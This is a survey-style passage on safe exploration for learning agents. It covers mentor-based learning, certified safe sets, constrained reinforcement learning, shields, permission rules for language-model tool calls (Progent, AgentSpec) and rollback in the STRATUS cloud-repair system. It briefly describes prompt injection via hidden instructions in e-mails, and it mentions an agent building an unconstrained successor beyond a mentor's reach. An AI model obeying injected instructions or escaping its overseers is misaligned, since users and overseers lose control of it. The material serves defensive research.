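An agent that only avoids catastrophe may be of little use. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to agents that also have to earn rewards, in environments with irreversible actions, infinitely many possible states and no resets. The agent's regret is the mentor's total reward minus the agent's when each runs for $T$ rounds from the same starting state. If the mentor's first action leads to a state that gives one point per round forever, and the agent's leads to one that never gives any, the agent's regret is $T - 1$. The same agent would count as a success under the standard that asymptotically optimal agents meet.

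The proof splits this regret into the reward the agent loses by ending up in worse states than the mentor would have reached and the reward it loses by choosing worse actions in the states it does reach. If an algorithm reliably avoids catastrophe, whatever the catastrophe is, the states it reaches must stay close to the mentor's, which limits the first loss. The regret is at most $T + 1$ times the total regret for avoiding catastrophe. With a million rounds, up to one point per round and a catastrophe regret of 1%, the agent loses at most about 10,000 points.

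So an agent can earn nearly as much as its mentor and gradually stop asking for help, even where some mistakes are final. Both the regret and the number of questions grow like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of quantities that describe a state. When $n$ is large, they grow almost as fast as $T$. The algorithm also has to know the class of policies that the mentor's policy belongs to and have a perfect detector of unfamiliar states. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry about the same cancer risk, but if the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the detector would have to treat the two as quite different. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

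Other results on mentors rest on different assumptions. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* assumes finitely many states and possible worlds, and its agent can eventually outperform its advisor. The advisor only has to avoid traps and take the best action with some small probability. Cohen, Catt and Hutter built an agent called Mentee that leaves all its exploration to a mentor, handing over control when it expects to learn a lot. In a ten-by-ten grid with hidden traps, the mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over about 6.7% of its steps and earned more reward than the mentor, while three asymptotically optimal agents explored until they fell into traps.

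Mentee's exploration is safe, but between questions it does what it expects to bring the most reward, and a wrong expectation could still lead it into a trap. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) addresses this by designing the agent to believe that rewards as low as $-L$ are possible, with $L$ very large, although real rewards lie between 0 and 1. (This $L$ is unrelated to the constant in local generalization.) After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from anything unprecedented and a lot to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the value the agent predicts falls to $-1$ or lower.

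A short program could recognize some types of event, such as the deletion of every backup. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that, for each such type, the agent's own policy never triggers the event before a mentor does if $L$ is large enough. Each extra bit in the program's length doubles the $L$ that the proof requires. The mentor needs to know only one safe action and doesn't have to recognize every dangerous one. However, no computer could run this agent exactly, and the agent avoids good new things as well as bad ones. It might also build a successor without the same constraints, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

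### Removing a premise

The argument assumes that the agent learns only by trying, which is no longer true when it has a mentor. The other ways to break the argument each depend on something that someone has to supply.

With **prior knowledge**, an agent can identify fatal actions in advance. If it has a map of the ten rooms with a 99% chance of being right about each door, independently of the others, its chance of getting through rises from 0.1% to about 90%. Raising that chance to 99% requires a map that is right roughly 99.9% of the time for each door.

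Wrong starting beliefs can make an agent too cautious or too reckless. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) constructs a set of starting beliefs under which an agent expects to get zero reward forever if it ever departs from a given policy. While the agent follows the policy, it sees nothing that contradicts this belief, so it keeps following it, however bad the policy is. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests the opposite error. The option most likely to earn a point sometimes loses 1,000, and an agent starts out believing that such a danger has a 1% chance of existing when the true chance is 99%. The paper's alternative agent ranks options by their worst value across all the worlds it considers possible, so it doesn't need the right probability, but someone still has to include the dangerous world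 among them.

A simulator helps only as far as it resembles reality, so the designers also need to know how wrong it could be. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), the agent starts with a cautious policy that the designers derive from a simulator or old data. Before each action, the agent adds the damage so far to a pessimistic estimate of the damage to come if it takes the action and then switches to the cautious policy. If the total reaches the limit, the cautious policy takes over at once.

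Wendl and colleagues proved that, with high probability, this keeps the expected cost within budget in every episode of learning, and the method also worked on a real robot. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe, that the agent's estimates of its own uncertainty are sound, and that the designers know how abruptly the environment can change from one state to the next. Each episode also begins with a reset, which would be impossible if the agent had deleted a company's only copy of its accounts.

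**Similarity between situations** lets an agent apply one safe experience to several situations. If neighboring rooms always had their safe doors on the same side, learning which door is safe in one room would be enough for all ten. But the agent still wouldn't know which door to try first. For that, it needs a mentor or a starting point already known to be safe. The methods in the next section rely on a safe starting point.

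**Permission to do nothing** removes the assumption that the agent must act. In Liaw and Plaut (2025), *Learning When Not to Learn*, the agent has no mentor. In each round it either abstains and earns zero, or follows an existing policy that can earn at most one point but lose any amount. The policy works well in familiar situations, and its reward changes only gradually as situations become less familiar. The agent tries the policy only within a trusted region around familiar situations, where a mistake would be bad but not catastrophic, and stops using it in any part of that region where the results are clearly poor.

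For inputs drawn independently from any fixed distribution, the average regret per round then goes to zero. Liaw and Plaut also proved that the caution is necessary. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always acts in its first round can have an infinite expected loss. If every situation is very unfamiliar, no algorithm does well, because abstaining doesn't reveal whether acting would have been better, and acting to find out risks too large a loss.

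Language-model agents also seem to benefit from permission to quit. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, 2025) tested 12 models on tasks that involved tools. Explicit instructions to quit when unsure raised their safety scores by an average of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered their helpfulness by only 0.03. But training had already taught these models a good deal about which actions tend to be dangerous. Quitting also has to be safe, as it is for an agent about to send an e-mail but not for one landing an aircraft.

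**Reliable undo** means that the agent can reverse any mistake. An agent that could always come back after going through a fatal door would get through the ten rooms with at most ten returns. The section on undoing failed attempts discusses how close real systems come to this.

### What "without human intervention" can mean

An agent needs knowledge of the dangers, though it doesn't need a person to approve each step. The exception is when abstaining or undoing an action is always safe, and even then somebody has to know that it is. People can supply the knowledge in advance, as a map, a tested simulator or a trusted fallback policy, or when the agent asks for it.

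*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* notes that for any task a person can do, the necessary knowledge already exists, and the hard part is getting it into the algorithm. Much of that knowledge is intuitive and hard to specify, which is a good reason to let the agent ask a mentor. Cohen, Catt and Hutter suggest that the mentor could be an existing agent that people trust to be safe, even if it isn't very good at the task. People would then need to establish that their trust is justified.

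Requests for help can be rare and still numerous. Again ignoring constants, the 2025 bound from Plaut and colleagues allows about 5.6 million questions in a billion decisions, or roughly one in 180, when one number describes a situation. When a situation takes ten numbers to describe, the bound allows about 390 million. An agent that makes a billion decisions a month would need either a machine as its mentor or much better starting knowledge.

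Cohen, Catt and Hutter compare the problem to raising a child. Parents try to arrange the surroundings so that a child who explores can break an arm but not a neck. By the time they stop protecting the child, it should have learned which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate. This works as long as the dangers of adult life resemble the ones the child has learned about. Before designers stop protecting an artificial agent, they have to find out whether the dangers it will face resemble the ones it has learned about.

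## Exploring only where safety is already established

An agent that starts somewhere safe can explore outward from there. It acts only within a safe set, which contains the states or actions that current evidence shows to be acceptable, and uses the measurements it takes there to add neighboring states. It needs to begin with a known safe starting point and a rule for judging states it has not visited.

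A harmless state can still trap the agent. For example, it may be able to stand safely on a ledge but not leave it. Most of the methods below therefore also require returnability, which means that from any state the agent enters, it has a safe way back to states already known to be safe.

### A way back

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) built their whole definition of safety on returnability. A Markov decision process is the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and the action. Imagine that somebody may recall the agent at a random time $T$. A policy is safe at level $p$ if some return policy would then satisfy

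$$\Pr(\text{the agent gets back to its home state after the recall}) \ge p.$$

The probability covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about how its world works. For a robot helicopter learning to fly, it is the chance of landing safely whenever the experimenters decide to stop. Moldovan and Abbeel did not require certainty because almost any physical machine has a tiny chance of breaking.

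Whether a state is safe depends on what the agent does there, so labeling each state safe or unsafe isn't enough. In one example, a safe policy and an unsafe policy pass through the same state, but the unsafe one keeps repeating a risky action there until it ends in a trap. The agent also needs to know which way back will work, not just that one exists. If two equally likely worlds have different ways back and the agent can't tell which world it is in, it will choose the wrong route half the time.

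Planning with averages is also dangerous. Suppose the door back is either always unlocked or always locked, with equal probability. On average the door opens half the time, so a planner that uses the average calculates a 99.9% chance of getting through within ten tries. The real chance is 50%, however often the agent tries.

Deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that works in all cases. Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm instead computes a pessimistic estimate of the chance that the agent can return. Every policy it accepts therefore meets the requirement, but it also rejects some policies that would meet it.

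The first tests used grids in which each square has a height from 1 to 5. The agent can drop any distance but can climb only one level at a time, and on entering a square it sees the heights of the surrounding squares. An explorer based on R-max, which goes wherever there is most to discover, dropped into places it could not climb out of. On the same map, the safe explorer uncovered every square. In another grid, a move east would strand the agent only if an unseen square had one particular height out of five, so the chance of return was 80%. The algorithm estimated this chance at 60%, and made the move only when the required chance of return was 60% or lower.

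In a larger test, a simulated rover explored a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. It could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but could climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. Moldovan and Abbeel measured how much each version reduced the uncertainty (entropy) of the rover's height map.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
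| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

Even the most cautious of these rovers learned more than twice as much as the unconstrained one, which soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that required 98% but planned with averages did as badly as the unconstrained one.

The 98% guarantee is much weaker over a long trip because it applies to each plan separately, and the rover makes a new plan after every step, with its current position as the new home. If every step used up the permitted 2% risk, the rover would have only a 13% chance of getting through 100 steps without being stranded.

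### Enlarging the safe set

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced SafeOpt. It searches for the best setting of something, such as an electrical stimulus to the spinal cord, while every setting it tries has to stay above a safety threshold. Berkenkamp (2016) extended the method to several constraints at once, so that engineers could use it to tune the control parameters of real robots. (The section on deciding which changes to keep comes back to safe regions in the space of a model's parameters.)

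SafeOpt can jump straight to any setting it has certified, but a rover has to drive there. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, adapted the method to agents that move. In their algorithm, SafeMDP, each state $s$ has an unknown safety score that must be at least $h$. The agent knows where each action leads, and it knows that the score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. It then repeats five steps:

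1. From its noisy measurements, it computes a range for each state that very probably contains the true score. Call the lower end of this range $l(s)$.
2. It certifies a state $s$ if some state $s'$ in the current safe set satisfies $l(s') - L\,d(s, s') \ge h$, where $d$ is the distance between them. In other words, the score at $s$ would be high enough even if it fell as fast as possible on the way there.
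3. It sets aside any certified state that it can't reach from the safe set, or from which it can't return through certified states.
4. Among the states that remain, it looks for those where a good reading could certify something new, and picks the one with the widest range.
5. It drives there along the shortest safe path, takes a measurement and starts again. It stops when the ranges are narrow enough.

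Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent never enters a state below the threshold. With the same probability, it also finds, after finitely many measurements, every state that a cautious agent could certify at the chosen accuracy.

Take a straight trail with exact readings. The score at the start is 0.8, the threshold is 0.2, and the score changes by at most 0.3 per unit of distance. The starting point certifies everything within

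$$\frac{0.8 - 0.2}{0.3} = 2 \text{ units}.$$

The agent walks to the 2-unit mark and reads a score of 0.5. That certifies another $(0.5 - 0.2)/0.3 = 1$ unit, so the agent may go on to the 3-unit mark. If the readings could be off by 0.1, the starting point would certify only about 1.7 units, and the agent would have to measure again before reaching the 2-unit mark. If there were a drop just before the 3-unit mark that the agent could go down but not back up, step 3 would rule that mark out, however high its score.

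Suppose the score can actually change by 0.6 per unit. At the 2-unit mark it could be as low as $0.8 - 2 \times 0.6 = -0.4$, far below the threshold, yet the agent is certified to go there. A correct certificate would have covered only 1 unit.

The agent might even encounter evidence of the mistake on the way. A reading of 0.2 at the 1-unit mark would be impossible if the assumed rate were right. But step 2 needs support from only one state, and the starting point still supports the 2-unit mark, so the agent would continue unless its designers had added a check for contradictions.

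Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a map of a 120-by-70-meter area of Mars that included a hill too steep for the rover to climb and a crater it could not leave. In 525 rounds, the rover explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach and never attempted an unsafe move. Without the return requirement, it quickly reached a place with no safe path to its next target. Without the safety threshold, it crossed the rim of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move. Without step 4's search for useful readings, it stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

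These runs used less cautious settings than the theorem requires. The ranges were narrower, and the rover used $L$ only to choose where to measure. Turchetta and colleagues explain that the theorem's settings make the agent very conservative, because every step beyond the known safe set uses up some of the permitted risk. The experiment shows that the method can work on real terrain, but it doesn't test the guarantee.

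### Where the smoothness limit comes from

SafeOpt's proof depends on the RKHS norm, a number related to $L$ that measures how irregular the score is as a whole. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) reports that setting this number too low easily leads to violations. If it is set very high, the algorithm can get stuck. Likewise, if the designers of the trail agent assume a cautious rate of 1, only points within 0.6 units of the start are certified as safe, and an agent that moves one unit at a time never leaves.

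According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), every earlier implementation its authors knew of avoided the problem by replacing the theoretical width of the ranges with a rule of thumb, usually the constant 2. The paper concludes that nobody can ensure the safety of these methods in practice while it depends on knowing a limit for the norm.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) addresses this by estimating the norm from data, and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe. It considers $L$ about as hard to estimate as the norm. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, think $L$ can be more intuitive than the norm. Either way, the agent's data come from places it already considered safe. A sudden drop in safety just outside those places may not show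 up in the data, so any estimate has to assume that the unexplored region resembles the explored one.

Murali and colleagues also counted violations while their agent was learning. Their algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, estimates each score by a weighted average of nearby measurements. This takes much less computation than the Gaussian processes that SafeMDP uses, for which the computation per update grows with the cube of the number of measurements. On a Martian map of 1,600 squares, a sixth of them too steep, CoLSAFE-MDP had no violations and an older Gaussian-process method had one. The exploration phase took 0.79 seconds of computing, compared with 10.73 for the older method.

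The saving in computation is convincing, but a difference of one violation is too small to show which method is safer. Neither method had any violations on an artificial grid. Murali and colleagues also used that grid's value of $L$ for the Mars terrain, so zero violations on Mars doesn't show that the limit was correct for that terrain.

### Limits on average cost

Many tasks have too many states for an agent to certify them one by one. The most common formulation for such tasks is the constrained Markov decision process. At each step $t$ the agent earns a reward $r_t$ and incurs a cost $c_t$, and it looks for a policy $\pi$ that solves

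$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c_t\right] \le d.$$

Here $d$ is the cost limit, $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later steps less weight, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over all the runs the policy could produce.

As with the delivery robot, a limit on average damage still allows a rare disaster, because many harmless runs can offset it. The designers can make the permitted disasters rarer by assigning them a higher damage score, but only for disasters they anticipated.

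The usual algorithms can also break the limit while they are still learning. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, measures how far a method exceeds the cost limit on average during training. On its Humanoid Velocity task, every method met the limit by the end, but all except one had exceeded it during training, which a comparison of the finished policies would not show.

The number of violations can be large. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) trained a standard algorithm, DrQ-v2, directly in an environment where every step on grass counted as unsafe. It took about 50,000 such steps before reaching its best performance. Four other methods took none because they trained entirely inside a learned simulator, so their result doesn't show how the agents behave once they leave it. The comparison also puts DrQ-v2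 at a disadvantage, since it was trained to maximize reward, with no objective of avoiding grass.

### Replacing a dangerous action

A shield, or safety layer, is a program that checks each action the learner proposes before it is carried out. If the action could lead out of the safe set or break a limit, the shield substitutes another, such as the nearest permitted action or the one a trusted backup controller would take. For example, if a learning drone proposes a dive close to the ground, the shield might make it hover instead. This keeps the learner safe whatever it proposes, provided that the shield's predictions are right and a safe alternative still exists.

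Shields can interfere with learning. In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), a safe controller took over abruptly whenever the learner came too close to danger. The takeovers were so frequent that the learner's predictions of future reward grew less and less accurate, probably because the data kept switching between the learner's behavior and the controller's. The paper's own method instead combines the two policies smoothly.

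Wendl and colleagues handle interruptions differently. Their cautious policy takes over when the predicted cost reaches the limit. The agent plans in a learned model of the world, where a takeover ends the run and the agent receives a low estimate of what the cautious policy would earn from that point on. The agent therefore learns to avoid takeovers when it can safely earn more by itself, and over time the cautious policy takes over less often.

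In a test of this method, a remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal behind three tires, making 60 control decisions per second. Over five repetitions, the measured cost stayed within the limit throughout learning, and by the end the car earned about twice the reward of the cautious policy. But the limit applied to expected cost, so the car may still have touched a tire.

*Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that defining safety more strictly, which narrows the safe set, leads to more violations during training, presumably because the learner has less room for error. In its experiments, violations became much rarer in the later stages.

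### Commands have no natural distance

On the Martian maps, a square next to a safe square is probably similar, but a language-model agent's commands have no comparable pattern. Suppose the agent that tidies a customer database runs `DELETE FROM customers WHERE id = 4127`, which removes one customer. Without `WHERE id = 4127`, the command removes every customer. A Python script and a shell command that look nothing alike can also delete the same file.

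It would be more useful to measure the distance between commands by their effects than by their texts, but the agent would have to know those effects in advance, and it explores to find them out. One harmless trial is therefore weak evidence about commands that look similar, and the rule in step 2 of SafeMDP has no usable input.

The nearest equivalent to a safe set is a list of permissions. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks every tool call before it is carried out. A tool call is a request to a program outside the model, such as one that sends e-mail. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, for instance that the agent may send Slack messages only to Alice. Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers. When a call is blocked, the agent receives an error message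 and can try something else.

Writing such rules by hand for every task would take too long, so a language model drafts them from the user's request. As the agent learns more about the task, the model proposes updates. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that the current rules allow and $A(P')$ the set under the proposed rules, Progent applies the update automatically only when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P),$$

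which means that the new rules allow nothing new. An SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions of this kind, does the checking. Any other update needs approval. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can only shrink, even if somebody has tricked the language model.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an e-mail. Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a collection of everyday office, banking and travel tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before.

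In these tests Progent approved every expansion of the rules automatically, to imitate a careless user. The results therefore show that the language model drafts good rules, and they don't depend on the guarantee that permissions only shrink. The first set of rules alone brought the AgentDojo figure down to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the rules and every expansion, the figure fell to zero, and only 6% of the updates needed a decision. The agent in the main tests ran on GPT-4o, now an old model. With Claude Sonnet 4, only 6.8% of the attacks succeeded without any defense, and Progent reduced that to 0.5%.

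An exploring agent can cause harm by accident, without any attacker. Progent blocks only the tool calls that its rules don't allow, and it does not try to prevent harm from permitted calls or from the agent's written answers. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that the guarantee depends on the rules being correct and complete, and that people easily make mistakes when writing rules.

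*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) deals more directly with accidents. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. When a household robot is about to pour a liquid, for example, the system checks whether the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as a houseplant. If the target is a laptop, the robot has to stop. Other rules respond by asking the user, carrying out a preset action, or having the language model reconsider. The checks take a few milliseconds.

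Without the rules, the robot carried out between 0% and 79% of the hazardous instructions, depending on the type of hazard. With them, it carried out none, and its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. In a test with risky programming tasks, the rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs that the agent tried to run. The share rises to 91% without two categories whose programs turned out not to contain the flaw in question. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them, about one in six, harmless.

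Wang and colleagues wrote these rules from detailed descriptions of the risks, so the results are weak evidence about dangers that nobody has described. They also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules from a tenth of the examples. For the household robot, these rules caught 71% of the hazardous cases, and 96% of what they blocked was hazardous. In the programming test, they caught 87% of the risky code. Some rules protected only the system files named in the examples and missed similar ones.

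### What permission rules keep an agent from finding out

One of o1's rules banned pouring altogether. A robot under this rule will never spill water on a laptop, but it will also never find out that it can water the plants. An agent whose call is blocked learns from the error message that the rule applies, but not what the call would have done.

SafeMDP's safe set grows when the measurements are good, whereas a set of permissions grows only when a person or an automatic approver allows it. Shi and colleagues found that an agent completed more tasks when its rules could expand automatically than when they stayed fixed after the first draft. But automatic approval also let through slightly more attacks than refusing every expansion. Having a person review each request can work better than either, though it makes the agent less independent.

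A gradual approach may be possible where an argument has a natural scale. Progent's rules can compare numbers, so a designer could let an agent issue refunds of up to \$5, check the first hundred, and then raise the limit to \$10. The loss on each refund can't exceed the limit, so the designer doesn't have to guess how quickly the danger grows. A second rule would have to cap the number of refunds, since a thousand wrong refunds of \$5 cost as much as one of \$5,000. The number of files a command deletes is a much poorer guide to the damage, because one file may be the only copy of the accounts.

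## Undoing failed attempts

If the system can undo a failed attempt, an agent can run a command that a permission rule might have blocked, look at the result and return to the earlier state if the attempt failed. This requires a checkpoint, which is a saved state of the system, and a rollback, which returns the system to that state.

Databases have long grouped operations into transactions that either succeed as a whole or change nothing. Cloud systems are harder to undo, and a few wrong commands can delete a disk that customers depend on. *Automatic Undo for Cloud Management via AI Planning* (Weber, Wada and colleagues, 2012) proposed using a planning program to work out how to reverse an operator's mistakes. Undo is still rare among today's agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

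*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of language-model agents that repair cloud systems without a person approving their actions. The paper includes both a formal guarantee and an experiment in which the system runs without its undo mechanism.

### Keep the repair or take it back

A cloud application such as a hotel booking site may consist of dozens of small programs on many machines. A platform called Kubernetes starts these programs, connects them and replaces them when they crash. When the application fails, one STRATUS agent detects the failure and another looks for the cause. Both have read-only access. A third agent plans and carries out a repair, and a fourth reverses the repair if it doesn't work.

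To judge a repair, the system needs a measure of how badly off the application is. Chen and colleagues define the severity of a state $s$ as

$$\mu(s) = w_1 |A| + w_2 |V| + w_3 |L|,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of active alerts, $|V|$ the number of violated service agreements (promises to customers about speed or availability, for example) and $|L|$ the number of unhealthy machines. The weights are positive numbers that the designers choose. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, an application with four alerts, four violations and one unhealthy machine has a severity of $4 + 8 + 3 = 15$. A total crash has infinite severity.

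The rule for repairs is called Transactional No-Regression:

1. Save the current state, $s_{\text{pre}}$.
2. Run a plan of at most $K$ commands, which leads to a new state, $s_{\text{post}}$.
3. Keep the result if the system has not crashed and $\mu(s_{\text{post}}) \le \mu(s_{\text{pre}})$.
4. Otherwise, undo the whole plan.

In one of the paper's examples, an application has a severity of 15, and the repair agent decides to replace the software image of one service (the packaged program from which Kubernetes starts it). The agent shuts down the running copies, installs the new image and starts three new copies. Severity rises to 24 during these steps. The new image turns out to be bad, and severity is 30 when the plan ends. Because this is above the starting level of 15, the undo agent restores the old state, and severity returns to 15.

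A successful update can also raise severity at first. In another example, severity rises from 15 to 22 while the service is down, then falls to 11 when the new copies start. Stopping at the first increase would have prevented this repair too, so STRATUS evaluates the plan only when it is finished.

### The guarantee

Chen and colleagues prove that the severity other agents see between plans never exceeds its level when STRATUS detected the failure. The proof has three assumptions:

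- *One writer at a time.* While one agent is changing the system, no other agent may change it.
- *Exact undo.* After a failed plan, the undo agent restores the checkpointed state exactly.
- *Bounded length.* No plan has more than $K$ commands.

The proof shows by induction that severity is at most its starting value, $b$, after every step. At the start, severity equals $b$. If it is at most $b$ before any given step, it is still at most $b$ afterward, as three cases show. If the agents only read, the system doesn't change. If the repair agent runs a plan and keeps the result, severity is no higher than before the plan. If the undo agent reverses the plan, the system returns to the state it was in before.

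The argument does not depend on the quality of the plans, so a weak model that proposes one terrible repair after another gets the same guarantee as a strong one. The limit $K$ ensures that each plan ends and caps how long one agent can keep the others from making changes, but it does not affect the inequality.

The result is a bound on the end state, like that of the delivery robot whose scratches a workshop repairs.

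### What undo added in the experiments

The main test used AIOpsLab, a benchmark with 13 repair problems that runs small cloud applications and breaks them on purpose. Chen and colleagues ran three versions of STRATUS with GPT-4o: the full system, one without retries, and one whose retries started from whatever state the last failed attempt had left.

| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
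|---|---|---|---|
| Undo and retry | 69.2% (9 of 13) | 13.5 minutes | \$0.88 |
| Retry without undo | 23.1% (3 of 13) | 20.4 minutes | \$0.93 |
| No retry | 15.4% (2 of 13) | 1.2 minutes | \$0.16 |

Without undo, retrying solved only one more problem than a single attempt and took about 17 times as long. The likely reason is leftover changes, as with the website's 16 suspect updates. A failed repair leaves wrong settings behind, so the next attempt has to deal with those as well as the original fault.

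The full version of STRATUS could retry up to nine times, with at most 20 commands per plan. It retried at least once on more than 80% of the problems and at least five times on more than 30%. The limit of 20 came from a test on all of AIOpsLab's problem types, including detection and diagnosis. STRATUS solved no problems with a limit of three and about 54% with a limit of ten, and raising the limit beyond 15 helped little.

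Retrying takes time. STRATUS spent between 22 and 35 minutes on each of the four problems it failed to solve. The benchmark's own agent, also running on GPT-4o, averaged 3.7 minutes and \$0.21 per problem, though it solved only 46.2% of them. STRATUS's average cost is a little misleading, because one problem with missing storage cost \$6.70, more than the other 12 combined, while the median was \$0.34.

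Solving nine problems rather than three is suggestive, but the comparison covers only 13 problems. By a standard significance test (Fisher's exact test), a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about one time in 20. This overstates the evidence, because the 13 problems cover only nine kinds of fault. Three of the problems are versions of the same wrong network port, and STRATUS solved all three.

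The 69.2% is probably on the high side too. Chen and colleagues tried five settings of the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, on the same 13 problems. The 69.2% came from the best setting, and the other four scored between 33.3% and 56.4%.

On a second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved nine of 18 problems both with and without undo, at an average cost of \$6.11 per problem with undo and \$5.13 without. It solved two when it could not retry. Restarting components solved eight of the problems, because the program that injected the faults did not recognize the restarted components and so did not inject the faults again. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this might not work in real systems, where a wrong setting or a faulty disk would remain after a restart. Undo is also of little use when restarts are enough, since a failed restart rarely makes the next one harder.

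Retrying helped on both benchmarks, but the case for undo rests on six extra problems in one of them. Even so, *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of reliability research, recommends rolling back agent actions and cites only STRATUS in support.

### Stronger models and other settings

GPT-4o is an old model, and a better one might need less undoing. Results for weaker models show that undo can't make up for poor repairs. The full STRATUS solved only 23.1% of the AIOpsLab repair problems with either GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.3. *AOI* (2026) reports the same figure for GPT-4o-mini and 15.4% for another small model, Qwen3-14B.

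The best evidence for stronger models comes from *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built by a team that includes several of STRATUS's developers. It has 90 problems, with faults in hardware and operating systems as well as in applications. The team ran each problem three times in a quiet system and three times with "noise", meaning brief, unrelated disturbances such as a program that crashes and recovers by itself.

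| Agent and model | Repaired without noise | Repaired with noise |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 61.9% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 41.9% |

Clark and colleagues credit the undo-and-retry mechanism for STRATUS's first place in the quiet system, but they did not run STRATUS without undo, so the table is not enough to confirm this. The results also don't show that undo gives a strong model a large advantage. Claude Code, a general coding agent without STRATUS's undo machinery, used the same model and came within three points of STRATUS without noise and 15 points ahead with it. On the 13 problems with entirely new kinds of failure, Claude Code led even without noise, by 74.4% to 59.0%.

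In the benchmark's quiet system, STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 repaired 61.5% of the failures it had misdiagnosed. It averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. Trial and error seems to have made up for part of the missing understanding, though some of these repairs were standard fixes that happened to match the symptoms.

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of undoing an attempt from the effect of remembering it. The experiments used an agent running on DeepSeek-V3, which worked on tasks in a simulated science world.

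| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| Neither rollback nor written lessons | 67.9% |
| Rollback only | 69.4% |
| Written lessons only | 70.5% |
| Both | 76.8% |

Rollback alone added 1.5 points and lessons alone added 2.6, but together they added 8.9. This is probably because an agent that rolls back without recording a lesson is likely to repeat its mistake, while recording a lesson without rolling back leaves the effects of the mistake in place.

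The agent's notes must leave out anything the rollback made false. Suppose the agent picked up a key, broke a lamp and then rolled back to a point before both. It should remember where the key was and how the lamp broke, but the note "I have the key" would now be false. Yu and colleagues therefore keep lessons about how the world works, a history of earlier attempts and an analysis of the latest failure, and take the agent's current position and possessions only from the restored checkpoint. In *AgentRewind* (2026), the agent similarly writes down disproved guesses and alternative strategies before it goes back. STRATUS also reflects on failed attempts, so its success on AIOpsLab is probably not due to undo alone.

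Rolling back too readily can do harm. GA-Rollback, an older method, rolled back about three times per task in the science world, compared with about once for the method of Yu and colleagues. Across three benchmarks with DeepSeek-V3, it averaged 47.7%, while an agent with no recovery method averaged 62.9%. Each rollback discards sound work along with the mistake and uses up steps that the agent could have spent on the task.

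### Harm while a plan is running

Chen and colleagues write that their rule caps the damage the agent can do, since the agent "cannot make the system observably worse" than it was at the start. Here "observably" means visible to the other agents between plans, and those agents don't include a customer whose booking fails in the middle of a plan.

In the failed update, severity doubled before the undo. Suppose the application spent two minutes at 24 and two minutes at 30. The extra harm, measured as severity above the starting level multiplied by time, is

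$$(24 - 15) \times 2 + (30 - 15) \times 2 = 48 \text{ severity-minutes}.$$

If a first attempt and nine retries all fail this way, they add up to 480 severity-minutes. The value recorded between plans would be 15 each time.

The limit $K$ doesn't cap this harm, because it counts commands, however much damage each one does. A single command can take down the whole application. A designer could add a ceiling on severity during a plan. A ceiling of 23 would have stopped the failed update at 24, before it reached 30, and would still have allowed the successful update, which peaked at 22. But nobody knows these numbers in advance, and a ceiling can't prevent the harm when a single command does all the damage at once.

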